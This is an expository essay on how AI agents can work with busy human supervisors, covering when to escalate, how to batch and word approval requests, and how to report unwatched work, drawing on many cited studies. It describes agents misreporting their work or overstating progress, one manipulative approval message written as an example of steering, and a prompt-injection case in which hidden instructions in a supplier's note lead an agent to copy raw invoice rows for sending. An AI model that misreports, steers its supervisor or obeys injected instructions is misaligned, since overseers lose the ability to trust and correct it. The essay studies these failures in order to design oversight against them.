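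These results come from a formula, and Turan assumed its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to any measurements. Turan acknowledges that the disadvantage of escalating everything follows directly from that assumption. Zhang and colleagues also simulated the human expert in their experiments, in which a system that tracked the expert's workload was more accurate than earlier methods. Their simulated expert warms up before tiring and recovers fully overnight, whereas Turan's starts at full reliability.

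Anthropic's testers, though, caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even at the start. A reviewer like that who received only the 25 riskiest actions would catch the dangerous one about 15% of the time, hardly better than if they received everything. Sending fewer requests helps mainly when the supervisor reads them.

The costs in these calculations are also a matter of judgement, so each company has to set its own. When Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions in the role of different reviewers, the pragmatic reviewer considered 87 safe and the cautious one 45.

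### Asking before the answer loses its value

Learning what "inactive" means helps the agent most before it has built a list of customers. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such answers lose value. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's run, whether or not the agent had asked. The study covered 84 task versions and more than 6,000 runs. The figures below are from one set of tasks that used various software tools, and show the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

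| When the agent got the missing information | Unclear goal | Unspecified data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

These runs took 6 to 20 actions, so "after 10%" means after the first or second action. The agent should therefore clarify the goal before it starts work. Information about a data source was less useful at first but lost its value more slowly, perhaps because agents found some of it by exploring. When it arrived near the end, agents did worse than if they had never received it, though the number of tasks was small.

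Information about rules and limits stayed more useful when it arrived late. In code-repair tasks, agents that learned of a missing constraint after 10% of the run succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 68% for those that learned of it after 90% of the run and 56% for those that never learned of it.

Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern by how much work already depends on the missing fact, since an answer can improve only what the agent has not yet committed to. This also shows when to raise a problem that nobody could have foreseen. The agent finds the support contracts three hours into the job, which would be late for a question about the goal, but it has not deleted anything yet, so the question keeps most of its value until the deletion.

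### Interrupting between tasks

The lead is also busy with other work. In *On the need for attention-aware systems*, Bailey and Konstan (2006) had 50 people do short computer tasks, such as adding numbers or answering questions about a text. Occasionally a window appeared with a news item or a decision about shares, which they had to deal with at once. Half the participants saw these windows during tasks and the other half between tasks.

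The people interrupted mid-task took 3% to 27% longer on the tasks, made twice as many errors, and reported 31% to 106% more annoyance. Each task lasted only about 30 seconds, so waiting for the next break would have delayed an interruption by a few seconds at most, but a lead may not reach a natural break for an hour.

Software can find some of these breaks. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) reports that statistical models detected them reasonably well, and that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when notifications were timed to arrive at a break.

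Programmers using AI assistants respond in a similar way. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers for five days as an assistant offered unprompted suggestions about their code. The developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came just after they had committed a change (saved finished work to the project's history). They dismissed 62% of those that came after they had turned down an edit by the AI. Timing may not fully explain the difference, since someone who has just rejected the assistant's work may not want another suggestion from it.

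Only some breaks are worth using. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found that task boundaries were the best moments for an assistant to step in, except that commenting after every completed block of code produced too many messages.

These studies are good evidence that timing changes how much attention an interruption takes (c), but none of them measured whether people made better decisions about the thing that interrupted them. A lead who isn't holding another problem in mind probably also catches more, but that is still a guess.

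### Saving requests for a batch

An agent that can't tell when the lead is free can save its requests for fixed times. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, tested this with phone notifications for 237 people in India. For two weeks, participants received notifications as usual, once an hour, three times a day or not at all.

People who got their notifications in batches at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm reported better concentration, less stress and more productive days than those with ordinary notifications. Hourly batches made almost no difference. People who received no notifications were more anxious and worried more about missing something. People with three batches a day also worried more about this, although participants could open any app to check. An agent that holds its requests for scheduled times should therefore make clear what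 counts as urgent enough to send sooner.

Fitz and colleagues measured how people felt, but not how well they responded. Unlike a phone, an agent may also have to stop work while it waits for the next batch. Interrupting at once makes sense if the delay would do more harm than the interruption. An agent that needs an answer by midnight to finish overnight should ask while the lead is still awake, but a question about the layout of the final report can wait until morning.

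Batching requests lets the agent put the riskiest one first and combine questions that have the same answer. But handling fifty requests in one sitting wears a reviewer down. A limit on the number of requests per batch or per day forces the agent to choose which decisions to escalate.

### What the agent can do while it waits

Waiting for an answer does less harm if the agent has other work to do. While it waits to hear about the support contracts, the agent in the customer-records job can back up the records, put the 300 customers in a separate list, write the deletion command for each possible answer and run a query to count the rows each command would delete. It can also continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, such as checking the other 11,700 customers for unpaid invoices.

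Work like this can still go to waste. Gulati and colleagues found that the later the missing information came, the more of the agent's earlier actions were unnecessary. Preparing both versions of a short command takes almost no effort, but building two versions of a large program may be worse than waiting. The lead could also feel pressure to accept a nearly finished version, so the agent should do the work that helps the lead choose before any work that assumes a particular choice.

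If the lead never replies, the agent has to decide what the silence means. Horvitz's LookOut treated an unanswered question as a sign that the user was busy. How long it waited depended on how likely the user was to want help. It then displayed an apology and disappeared without acting.

An agent should not treat silence as approval for an irreversible step. A part-time supervisor who doesn't reply has most likely not seen the message, and would have been just as silent if the request had been unsound. Suppose an agent asks to delete some records and goes ahead after two hours without a reply. If the supervisor was in a long meeting all that time, nobody decided to delete them. Waiting until morning would delay the work by a night, while the loss of the records may be permanent.

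The agent can often reasonably go ahead with steps that are easy to reverse. It can write "I'll leave out customers with support contracts unless you tell me otherwise" and continue with the list, because a wrong guess does little harm and the lead can still change it. Following the basic rule would often lead to the same choice.

The choice is harder when waiting also does irreversible harm, for example if the database is running out of space and will soon start losing new orders. The lead can make a real decision about such cases in advance, when there is time to think, for example by instructing the agent to pause the job and call the engineer on duty.

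An approval can also go out of date. If the agent made its list at midnight and the lead approves it at 9:55, some customers on it may have placed an order in between. The agent should check the list again before it deletes anything, and go back to the lead if the list has changed in a way that matters.

### How many agents one person can supervise

A request also has to wait if the lead is busy with another agent. In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep working:

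fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If an agent works for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of the lead's time, including time to recall the job, the fan-out (the number of agents one person can supervise) is 60 ÷ 10, or 6.

This assumes that the lead turns to each agent the moment it stops. Mary Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time, which includes both the queue behind other robots and the time before the operator notices that one has stopped:

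fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent waits 15 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from six to three. The formula is rough because it counts waiting as time used by the lead, who could be answering another agent. Still, it shows how quickly delays reduce the benefit of adding agents. Long and colleagues' participants also most often ran three sessions.

Even three agents are too many for a part-time supervisor in this example. Each agent needs 10 minutes of attention an hour, so a lead with 12 minutes an hour to spare between calls can keep up with only one. The lead would have to let the others wait or give them jobs that need less attention.

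Fan-out can rise for bad reasons. If the lead stops reading requests and cuts the interaction time from ten minutes to five, the original formula gives a fan-out of 11 instead of six. An agent that guesses when it should ask has a longer neglect time, which also raises fan-out. A company that judges its supervisors by the number of agents they run would reward both behaviors.

### Late handoffs at Alibaba

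The best field evidence on the timing of handoffs comes from customer service, where a person has to take over a conversation that has already gone wrong. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with 647 service workers and about 680,000 chats. Workers in one group supervised an AI agent that handled some routine chats, while dealing with other customers directly. Workers in the other group handled every chat without the agent.

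The workers did remote gig work, paid by the chat, and generally did not work a full day. They handled about three chats at once, so they divided their attention much as a lead with several agents does, but serving customers was their main task while they were on shift.

Software monitored the AI agent's chats and called in the worker when a request went beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or the customer showed frustration or doubt (an emotional one). Workers could also step in unprompted. Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one from the group without the agent. In the table, repeat contact means the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. The changes in duration are percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

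| How the chat went | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Repeat contact | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

After a technical escalation, workers got customers about the same result as if a person had handled the whole chat, though it took longer. They mostly did not match that result after emotional escalations, which tended to come late in a chat, when the customer was already annoyed. Technical escalations and those that workers started themselves came much earlier.

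Workers also put less effort into the chats they took over after an emotional escalation, sending 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. They were also less likely to take the initiative in explaining or following up. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers tried less hard because they thought the conversation was beyond saving. The workers showed about as much empathy as in other chats, so they seem to have put less effort specifically into solving the problem.

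The experiment randomly assigned workers to have the agent or not, but it did not randomize the type or timing of escalations. The emotional group is defined as chats in which the customer became frustrated. Wang and colleagues matched these with chats that began in a similar mood, many of which presumably went well, so the comparison probably exaggerates the harm done by the late handoff. Only 17% of chats received a rating. Customers also gave lower ratings when the agent finished the job alone, but they did not come back more often, so they may simply have disliked how it wrote.

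Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the customers they served themselves, and those customers rated them slightly higher, by 0.09 points. This modestly supports the idea that handing routine work to an agent frees attention for other work. Yan's short experiment could not show this effect.

An agent should hand over while the person can still change the outcome, even if the agent might still solve the problem itself. A coding agent can make a problem harder to take over even though it has no customer who might lose patience. If it lacks permission to read the support contracts and tells the lead at once, the lead has one decision to make, but if it tries four workarounds first, the lead also has to find out what each one changed.

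## Writing an approval request

Suppose the agent in the customer-records job has found the support contracts and stopped before deleting anything. The lead opens its message at 9:55, five minutes before a meeting, and sees this:

> Run this command?
>
> `DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_purchase < '2024-12-05';`
>
> Yes / No

The command would delete 12,000 customers, including the 300 who still pay for support, but neither number appears in it. Even a lead who understands database commands and reads this one carefully has no way to spot the problem.

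### Prompts that show a command and hide its effect

Prompts like this have contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described possible attacks or flaws that had not yet hurt anyone. The way users approved actions was one of the causes in 105 reports. Of those, 80 involved users letting actions run without approval, and 31 involved prompts that gave users too little information to judge (a few involved both).

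In one of the paper's examples, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The approval prompt displays a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The user has to work out from the code that it only changes one word. The prompt also includes an option to skip future approvals for the editing command the script uses, so one click on a harmless edit could let later edits through without review. Short commands can be just as opaque. `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

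These reports can't show how often unclear prompts cause harm, because people rarely post about the times nothing went wrong. Some of the 31 users might also have approved a clear prompt out of habit.

Zhong and colleagues propose showing the user the effect itself. They built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them. The user reviews a list of files the agent added, changed or deleted, and can discard the changes. YoloFS requests approval in advance only for actions that can't be undone, such as reading a password. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed the user less.

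Such a system can't cover a live database, but the agent can get a similar preview by first searching for the records that match the deletion's condition.

### Does more context lead to better decisions?

Supervisors may still be unable to judge a single action from its effect alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine to anyone who doesn't know what the agent did earlier.

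Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table adds sensitivity (d′), calculated from the two approval rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Sound requests approved | d′ | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 16 seconds |
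| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier events as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 33 seconds |

People became somewhat more reluctant to approve requests, but they also got better at telling unsafe requests from sound ones. Most of the improvement came from giving them more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with so few people the benefit is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the one before it, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the danger depended on several steps in sequence, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each version, so one sentence may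 be too short to explain a complicated history.

As in Yan's experiment, unsafe requests were far more common than in real work. The fuller versions were also more tiring, with reported workload rising from 27 out of 100 for the short description to 43 for the combined statement.

The extra 17 seconds matter if requests are frequent. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 actions would have needed manual approval, and an extra 17 seconds on each would add up to almost three and a half hours. For the three that reached the user, the total would be less than a minute, so the filters have to come first.

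### The deletion request, rewritten

With this in mind, the agent could send the lead the following message instead of the bare command.

> **Should I delete the records of 300 customers who still pay for support?**
>
> You asked me to "clear out the inactive customer records". I took "inactive" to mean no purchases for two years, which covers 12,000 customers, but 300 of them have a paid support contract (see list). I can:
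>
> 1. Keep the 300 and delete the other 11,700
> 2. Delete all 12,000
> 3. Delete nothing and stop the job
>
> We can undo the deletion for 30 days from last night's backup, but not after that.
>
> I checked purchases and support contracts at 9:50 today. I haven't checked whether the backup restores properly, or whether the law requires us to keep any of these records.
>
> If you don't answer, I won't delete anything. Waiting until this afternoon does no harm.

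The message is about 130 words long, so the lead can read it on a phone before the meeting. It adds seven things to the original prompt, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Element | What changed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The decision | The question about the 300 comes first | The results for Chrome's warnings, though putting the question in the first line is a design judgment |
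| The effect | Numbers of customers replace a database command | Hossain and colleagues' experiment and the 31 reports of uninformative prompts |
| The original instruction | The agent quotes it and admits its own interpretation | The same experiment, which added the instruction and the log together |
| What nobody can undo | The backup has an end date | Design judgment, supported by reports of permanent losses |
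| What the agent checked | The limits of its checks are visible | Design judgment |
| The alternatives | Three outcomes replace yes and no | Limited evidence from data analysis |
| No answer | The lead knows that waiting is safe | Design judgment |

The request should state how the agent interpreted "inactive", because the lead never chose that interpretation. A prototype in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) similarly uses "decision cards" to show choices the agent made that the user's instruction left open. Quoting the instruction also lets the lead check the action against it. Hossain and colleagues found that their monitoring software also needed the user's restrictions for comparison. Without them, it caught 30 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms tripled.

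In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 40% of the losses with a known outcome were permanent. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission tools make it clearer whether an action is reversible. "Backed up" is too vague, because the lead needs to know how long the backup will last and whether anyone has tested it. The "not checked" line guards against comforting assumptions, such as the trust some people in the plug-in experiment placed in their antivirus software.

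Salerno and colleagues also want tools to distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. A plain "no" to the original command could mean "keep the 300" or "stop the job", and the agent would have to guess which. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested the effect of showing people other analyses an agent could have carried out. The study's 48 novice analysts deferred less to an extreme result when they saw the alternatives, but took over two minutes longer, according to Pipeline Mag's AI-written article *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026). Nine alternatives were not clearly better than three.

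Wherever possible, the numbers in the message should come from the database search and the harness's own records rather than the agent's memory. In the file reports where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing were wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. Hossain and colleagues therefore took their facts from a separate recorder, but their monitor still missed or could not judge 13 of 120 violations. They have not yet tested whether people notice when its summary is wrong, so the lead needs a list of the 300 customers to open and check.

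### Should the agent recommend an answer?

The rewritten request doesn't recommend any of its three options, because if the lead would follow any recommendation, the approval adds no check on the agent. There is still a good case for recommending one. The agent has spent hours on the records and the lead has five minutes, so a recommendation would save time, and if the agent is usually right, following it would usually give a good result.

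Experts often follow an agent's recommendation. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial in which 50 people experienced in causal analysis worked with Claude Code. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they had to estimate what an advice programme had done for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. Along the way they made four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would argue for, and the agent was instructed to do so honestly.

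Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The agent's positions, assigned by coin flip, also seem to have shaped participants' final recommendations. In an exploratory analysis, those positions alone correctly predicted 82% of recommendations to expand or end the programme, while always guessing the more popular answer would have been right 61% of the time. When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

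Nobody in the trial made a mistake by agreeing, because both options were reasonable. The participants were also new to the subject, and someone with no strong view may sensibly accept a competent colleague's suggestion. The agent was instructed to take a side and seldom explained why an expert might prefer the other option. An agent that presented both options might have had less influence. Still, the trial shows that a signature proves little, since most of these experts would have approved the opposite method if the coin had landed the other way.

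Giving reasons for a recommendation does not necessarily help. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. People accepted more of the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, when it explained them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answers, when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check.

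Suppose the agent recommends keeping the 300 customers because "they are valuable relationships". The lead can only agree or disagree. If the agent instead writes that all 300 have active contracts and attaches the list, the lead can check three of them. The second reason is more useful, even though it is less persuasive.

Newer work with language models has mixed results. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Some saw AI advice automatically, some had to click for it, and others got advice that encouraged them to reflect. Depending on the design and the bias involved, the advice could slow down a hasty decision or supply a plausible reason for a bad one. People can also still follow the agent when it presents options clearly. One researcher interviewed for *Atlas* (2026) reported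 taking the agent's top recommendation 80% of the time when it listed possible decisions with its reasons. Nobody checked how good the recommendations were, so following them may have been the right choice.

A sensible compromise is for the agent to recommend an answer when it knows more than the lead and can show why. If the question is which of two commands will finish before morning, the agent should give its answer and the test results. Whether the company can accept losing 300 paying customers' records depends on priorities the agent doesn't know, so it should describe what each option would do and leave out its own preference unless the lead asks. No experiment has established this rule, but it keeps the agent from influencing the decisions where the lead is most needed.

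A request can favour an option without using the word "recommended". Asking whether to run a command already suggests running it, and even a list has to put one option first. The first option in the rewritten request keeps the paying customers. That order slightly favours caution, which seems right when the alternative is a deletion that becomes permanent in 30 days.

### Making the supervisor think first

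Another way to limit the agent's influence is to make the lead think before approving. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people making decisions about the nutritional content of meals. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. As a group, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy demanding mental work.

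The lead could likewise answer "Do we keep customers who have a support contract but no purchases?" before seeing any recommendation. According to KIberblick, the agent in the trial with Claude Code gave its view before the participant had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. Answering first might therefore help, though not reliably, because when participants had already taken a side and the agent argued against it, 60% switched.

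The other common obstacles are delays, typed confirmations and required choices. Retyping the key words helped web users more than a plain delay did, but typing "DELETE" is unlikely to help the lead as much, because the word is the same for 11,700 customers as for 12,000. Typing the number of paying customers affected would at least direct attention to the right fact. A required choice with no default does this with less effort, because the lead can't answer without deciding what happens to the 300.

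Every obstacle takes time, so whether it is worth adding depends on what it could prevent. Suppose typing a confirmation takes 30 seconds. The expected loss from the deletion without a backup was two hours, so the extra step saves more time than it takes if it raises the lead's catch rate by just half a percentage point. A routine edit with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an hour's repairs has an expected loss of 3.6 seconds, so a 30-second step would waste time even if it caught every mistake.

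This calculation leaves out two other drawbacks. People may refuse sound requests to avoid the typing, and they get used to typing a confirmation much as they get used to clicking "yes". A team should therefore reserve typed confirmations for a few kinds of action, such as permanent deletions and payments above a certain size. If the lead has to type one every day, the team has probably set the limit too low. The three options are probably enough for the customer records as long as the backup works. A typed confirmation would make more sense for a deletion with no backup.

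### Accurate but steering

An agent can also write a request in which every statement is true and still push the lead towards a particular answer. Suppose the lead had received this message instead, with the first button large, green and already selected:

> **Your clean-up is ready to finish**
>
> All 12,000 customers on the list have bought nothing for two years, and I have backed up every record. Approve now and I can finish before your 10:00 meeting.
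>
> **[Finish the clean-up]** [Leave it unfinished]
>
> *Details: some accounts on the list have other active services.*

The lead would probably approve this and believe that nobody would miss the records. The 300 paying customers appear only as "some accounts" in the small print, which few people read. The backup exists, but the message omits its 30-day limit. The meeting is real too, but the deletion doesn't have to happen before it. No button lets the lead delete the inactive customers and keep the paying ones. A lead who wants that has to choose "Leave it unfinished", which sounds like a failure.

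Website designers have used the same methods, known as "dark patterns", for years. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies how manipulative websites affect agents and the people who oversee them. It defines several dark patterns, including three that appear in the message above: hiding information that could influence a decision, arranging options to steer people towards one of them, and selecting a harmful setting in advance.

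Supervisors may not notice that an agent is steering them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues tested this with 233 people. Some participants consulted an AI advisor with a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, such as a fitness tracker that locked the buyer into a subscription. These advisors multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight. Yet in the financial scenarios, 87% of the people who used one version of the hidden-aim advisor and 79% of those who used the other still called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral advisor.

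Those advisors were trying to mislead people, but an agent could write the steering message without intending to mislead anyone, for instance because its training rewarded messages that users approved. To find the problem, a team therefore can't rely on whether the lead is satisfied or whether every sentence is true.

A more useful check is to have a second model write the strongest accurate case for refusing, using the records of what the agent did. Here it might write, "300 of these customers still pay us for support, the backup disappears in 30 days, and nobody has tested it." Any fact in that case that would change the lead's answer belongs in the main text of the request. This is a design judgment that still needs testing, and the second model could miss the same things as the first. But it would have told the lead about the paying customers at 9:55.

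## Reporting on work the supervisor did not watch

Suppose the lead decides to keep the records of the 300 customers with support contracts, then goes into the 10:00 meeting. The agent deletes the other records that afternoon, and the lead doesn't open its messages until the next morning. The agent no longer needs permission for anything, but the lead has to judge the finished work from a report, and if the report is wrong, the mistakes go uncorrected.

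An agent's work keeps changing while the person is away, as *Omo* (2026) points out, so even a lead who remembers where things stood may be out of date. *Calm Agent* (2026) argues that people who return to a task should be able to understand its state without reviewing its full history. Reading the full log is unrealistic because, at the speeds that Long and colleagues cite, an hour of continuous output from an agent would take seven to nine hours to read. A summary is short enough to read, but it can hide the step that went wrong. For example, "Identified the inactive customers" could describe a correct search or one that overlooked a category of orders.

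### What people miss in logs and summaries

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies from Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites for its user and displays a trace, a running list of its steps with screenshots and short summaries.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and could consult the whole trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common problem, which affected six people, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three of them noticed but still did not reach the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online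 basket and believed it, although the basket held only two.

The participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three kinds of summary. In the second study, people looked at finished tasks with these summaries and decided whether the agent's answer was correct.

| Summary | What it shows | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
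| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | The answer and its reasons in prose, linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it can show a sensible plan without showing that the agent carried out one step badly. The specification drew attention to the result instead. One participant preferred it because it was the only summary that showed what the agent could not find.

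The comparison is rough. Each kind of summary was tested on different tasks, and some tasks may have been easier. Each percentage of wrong answers is based on about 23 judgements, so the gap between the flowchart and the specification is six answers. The specification also took longest, and several people found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done.

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the matching steps in the trace. Twelve new participants each judged some answers with this design and some with the ordinary trace. The table's counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from averages in the paper.

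| | Ordinary trace | New design |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new design helped people find errors about 15% faster, but it didn't help them find more. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. When people missed an error, they were more confident with the new design. That result is based on 11 misses per design, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from almost nothing to very large.

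The green check marks may have contributed to this confidence. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but deliberately kept the agent's mistakes. If a requirement was wrongly recorded as met in the agent's trace, they put a green check mark beside it. An agent that fills in its own checklist would do the same, so a report should mark a requirement as met only if something other than the agent has confirmed it.

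*Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer improvement from a system that did not rely on the agent to notice its own mistakes. Thirty people did arithmetic while an agent filled in a spreadsheet and made mistakes. A separate model compared screenshots from before and after each action. As errors accumulated, a small window turned from green to yellow, orange and finally red, at which point the agent paused. When people returned to the spreadsheet, they got a spoken summary, drawn partly from the agent's own messages, and a replay of the main actions. Participants had 1.3 spreadsheet errors on average with this system, compared with 2.5 when the agent only sent chat messages, and did not spend noticeably more time watching the agent.

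The sessions lasted only eight minutes, and the study cannot separate the effects of the colours, the pause and the replay. A third version, which showed short text updates in a window that never changed colour, was hardly better than chat. One participant said it "made it seem everything was fine".

### Confidence in code that passes its checks

A result can also look fine because it passed a test. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

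They fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 defects they missed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the supplied checks to test the code, but in 23 cases their extra checks were too general to be much use, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own work. Only 35 cases produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, and in five of those the participant did not recognise it. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero.

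A supervisor therefore learns little from "All checks passed" without a list of what the checks leave out. With a line such as "No check covers refunds", these participants would have known where to look.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, people fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). This drop is only weak evidence, because just six people contributed to the second figure and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Over the whole study, people also fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. If the drop holds up, a visible mistake in one morning's report would do little to keep the lead attentive after a few good reports.

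### How hospitals hand over patients

Doctors face a similar problem at every change of shift, when they take responsibility for patients they have not been watching. Many hospitals use a format called I-PASS, named after the initials of its five steps, which AHRQ's *Tool: I-PASS* sets out. (AHRQ is the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.)

Suppose a doctor is handing over a child with pneumonia for the night. The doctor starts with illness severity and describes the child as a "watcher", someone who is not in immediate danger but could get worse. The patient summary then covers why the child came in, the treatment so far and the plan. The action list assigns each remaining task to someone and gives it a time, such as checking a blood result at midnight. For situation awareness and contingency planning, the doctor explains what might happen overnight and what to do about it, such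 as when to call intensive care. In the last step, synthesis by receiver, the night doctor summarises what they heard, asks questions and restates the main tasks, while the outgoing doctor is still there to correct any misunderstanding.

The main evidence comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), a trial that covered 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals. After the hospitals introduced the I-PASS handoff program, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable cases of harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

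The trial compared each hospital before and after the change, with no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. Unpreventable harm stayed at about three cases per 100 admissions, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from healthier patients or from staff recording less. Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the practice going, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the format, and how much the restatement contributed is unknown.

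Doctors do not always follow the format. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this its most evident limitation and cites a study in which an electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96%. An agent can fill in every part every time, so with agents the supervisor's part is more likely to be the problem.

Four of the steps carry over easily:

| I-PASS step | In an agent's report |
|---|---|
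| Illness severity | Whether the job needs a person, and by when |
| Patient summary | What the supervisor asked for and what the agent did |
| Action list | What remains to be done, by whom and by when |
| Situation awareness and contingency planning | What could still go wrong, and how to reverse it |

The restatement is harder to transfer but could be the most valuable step. If the lead replies, "Good, so nobody we deleted has ordered anything for two years", the agent can point out that it did not check phone orders. "Thanks, looks good" would not have revealed the misunderstanding. But restatements take effort, and a lead who had to write one every day might start copying phrases from the report. They make most sense for jobs whose mistakes will soon become permanent, and they still need testing with agents.

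I-PASS mainly guards against leaving something out. A night doctor can examine the patient and seldom has to wonder whether the treatment a colleague described took place, but someone supervising agents has to wonder whether the reported work was done.

### How often agents misreport their work

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of the reports (37%), at least one claim went beyond the records or contradicted them. The paper also analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, 69% of which overstated how much the agent had achieved.

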